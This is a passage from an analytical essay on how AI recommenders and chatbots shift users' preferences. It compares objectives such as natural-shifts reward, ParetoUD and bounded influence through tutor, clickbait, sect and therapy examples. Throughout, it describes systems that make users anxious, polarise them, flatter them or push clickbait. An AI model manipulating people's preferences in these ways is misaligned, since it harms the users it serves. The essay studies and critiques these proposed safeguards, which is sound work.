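| No help | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Ten proofs | 20 | 50 | Yes |
| Eight answers, two proofs | 36 | 10 | Yes |
| Ten answers | 40 | 0 | No |

Asking for proofs changes the student, but both her September self and her June self prefer it to having no tutor. Under the natural-shifts and constrained objectives, the tutor would give her ten answers instead. This is because natural-shifts uses only the September student's scores, and the constraint rules out turning her into the June student.

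The Pareto condition excludes leaving the student without help, since ten proofs are better for both her September self and her June self. But it doesn't rank ten proofs, eight answers with two proofs, and the mixtures in between, because more answers suit her September self while more proofs suit her June self. The rule therefore permits good teaching but doesn't require much of it.

ParetoUD has an advantage over real-time reward because it never compares one self's scores with another's. Under real-time reward, adding 200 to all of natural Bob's scores changed which policy was best. Under ParetoUD, the same change would add 200 to both sides of his comparison and leave the result the same.

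The rule also gives a veto to selves who may never exist. This helps the student when her June self blocks a policy of ten answers that would have prevented that self from existing. But suppose the tutor could also mock the student until she hated mathematics, and this third self scored "no help" as 1 and everything else as 0. This self would veto every lesson, even though no sensible tutor would create her. A more capable system can bring about more cognitive states, so fewer of its policies may pass.

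Approval from all of a person's possible selves may not be enough to protect him. In their example of the man who drinks too little water, Carroll and colleagues list making him anxious about dehydration as the best policy under ParetoUD. Each of his possible selves prefers drinking two units to drinking one. The anxious self counts its anxiety on both sides of the comparison, so it approves of the policy that made it anxious.

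When no action passes this test, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build the system. That question is reasonable for a system that shows people conspiracy theories, but harder for a therapy chatbot whose patient objects to being challenged.

### Limiting the size of the change

A developer could also accept some influence and cap it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, so developers should govern this influence instead of trying to eliminate it. One of their proposals, *bounded influence*, measures how far a person's expected preferences under a policy $\pi$ differ from those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

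$$\Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

Here $d$ is some measure of distance between preferences. A policy is admissible only if it stays within a total budget $B$ and a limit $\delta_{\max}$ at each step:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0) \leq B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0) \leq \delta_{\max} \ \text{ for all } t$$

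Unlike the constrained objective, this allows a chatbot to tell people things. Kanwal and Tran intend the limit at each step to control the speed of change, but it controls the distance from the baseline. If $\delta_{\max}$ is 1, a system may shift someone by 0.9 in a day, while one that shifts her by 0.1 a week breaks the limit in the eleventh week. To limit speed, they would have to bound how much that distance grows from one step to the next.

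The total budget penalises changes that last. A shift of 1 that wears off after five steps uses 5 units, and a shift of 0.5 that persists for fifty steps uses 25. A passing obsession could therefore use less of the budget than a modest but permanent gain in understanding.

Comparing expected preferences also misses some influence. Suppose a feed is equally likely to move a centrist user one unit to the left or one unit to the right. Her expected position stays in the centre, so the measured influence is zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition would detect this influence because it compares the probabilities themselves.

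A lesson and a lie can change a person's preferences by the same amount, so a cap on the size of the change can't separate them. Kanwal and Tran therefore add other constraints, including one that forbids a system from increasing factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. They leave open how to measure preferences, which distance to use, and where to set $B$ and $\delta_{\max}$.

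The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. It reviews a large body of research showing that experience changes preferences. In one of the experiments it cites, altering the news feeds of 689,003 Facebook users changed the emotions they expressed. These findings support the premise that systems influence people, but nobody has yet shown that a system trained under these limits would be both useful and safe.

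Kanwal and Tran also criticise ParetoUD as too conservative because, they say, inaction always satisfies it. Inaction does always satisfy unambiguous desirability, but the Pareto condition can exclude it, as it does for the student. They also expect the rule to recommend inaction often in real cases, which is still plausible because people's possible selves disagree about so much.

### What it means to do nothing

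All these methods need a baseline, and a feed can't do nothing, because it has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing news as inaction, on the grounds that a recommender using readers' upvotes would probably show it by default. They admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. With the scores used above and a user who starts out trusting, changing the default changes what every rule recommends:

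| Rule | If the default is news | If the default is clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Natural-shifts reward | Clickbait throughout | Clickbait once, then news |
| Constrained real-time reward | News | Clickbait |
| ParetoUD | News | Clickbait |

(The table assumes that the constraint also covers the user's state after the last item. The formula leaves that state out, so as written it would let the system end with the other kind of item whenever that scored higher.)

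ParetoUD reproduces the default because the trusting and disillusioned users disagree about everything, so any departure from the default makes one of them worse off. A random default doesn't avoid the problem, because if it shows news half the time, the only policies that meet the criterion also show news half the time on average. Random recommendations aren't neutral either, since they slightly polarised the simulated users in Kasirzadeh and Evans's experiment.

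For a chatbot, the baseline of doing nothing could mean staying silent, but a user who gets no answer may ask a friend or another chatbot. If the baseline includes a rival chatbot that flatters her, a company's chatbot could flatter her just as much without being counted as influencing her.

The starting point of the comparison also matters. A user who has spent five years on a platform may have acquired her present tastes from its earlier recommenders, and if the comparison starts today, her natural development would build on those tastes. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose estimating her original preferences from her later choices, then simulating her whole history again under a different recommender. The estimate would be less certain the longer she had used the platform.

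### Whether natural development deserves authority

"Natural" here means only that this system had no part in the change. If a woman's friends are drawing her into a sect, her natural development is to become obedient to it. Under the natural-shifts objective, her chatbot would serve the preferences she was going to have as an obedient member. Under the constrained objective, it could not tell her anything that might make her reconsider. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention isn't enough when a person's existing course involves addiction, violence or discrimination.

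A defender could reply that the baseline defines what the system is responsible for, without implying that the natural course is good. A company that sells a news app has no mandate to counteract the influence of its readers' friends, and most people wouldn't want it to try. This is a good argument for caution in feeds and general assistants, but it is weaker for a tutor or a therapist, whom people seek out because they want to change course.

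Suppose that, without the chatbot, Charlie would never have questioned his unhealthy ways of thinking. Under the natural-shifts objective, the chatbot would then encourage this thinking indefinitely, and the constrained objective would forbid the chatbot from helping him question it. ParetoUD might let the chatbot challenge him, because he only has to prefer a challenging chatbot to none. Many patients would, even if they would rather have a soothing one. But if a patient is afraid to leave his house and would rather have no therapist than one who suggests a short walk, ParetoUD would forbid the suggestion, even if he might be grateful for it later.

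Charlie may also have asked for help to change, but none of these rules can take that request into account directly. In a DR-MDP, a reward function scores what happens in the world and what the system does, but not a person's move from one cognitive state to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model so that people could score such moves. The frightened man could then give a high score to losing his fear and a low score to the walk, and somebody would have to decide which score mattered more.

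Kanwal and Tran suggest choosing a different baseline for each setting, such as a human tutor for an AI that teaches. This would allow the changes that ordinary teaching causes, but the developer would have to decide which kind of human tutor to compare against, and a teacher who drills formulas changes students differently from one who makes them argue. A limit on the distance from this baseline would also apply in both directions, so a student who came to enjoy mathematics far more than she would have with the human tutor would exceed it, as would one who came to hate the subject.
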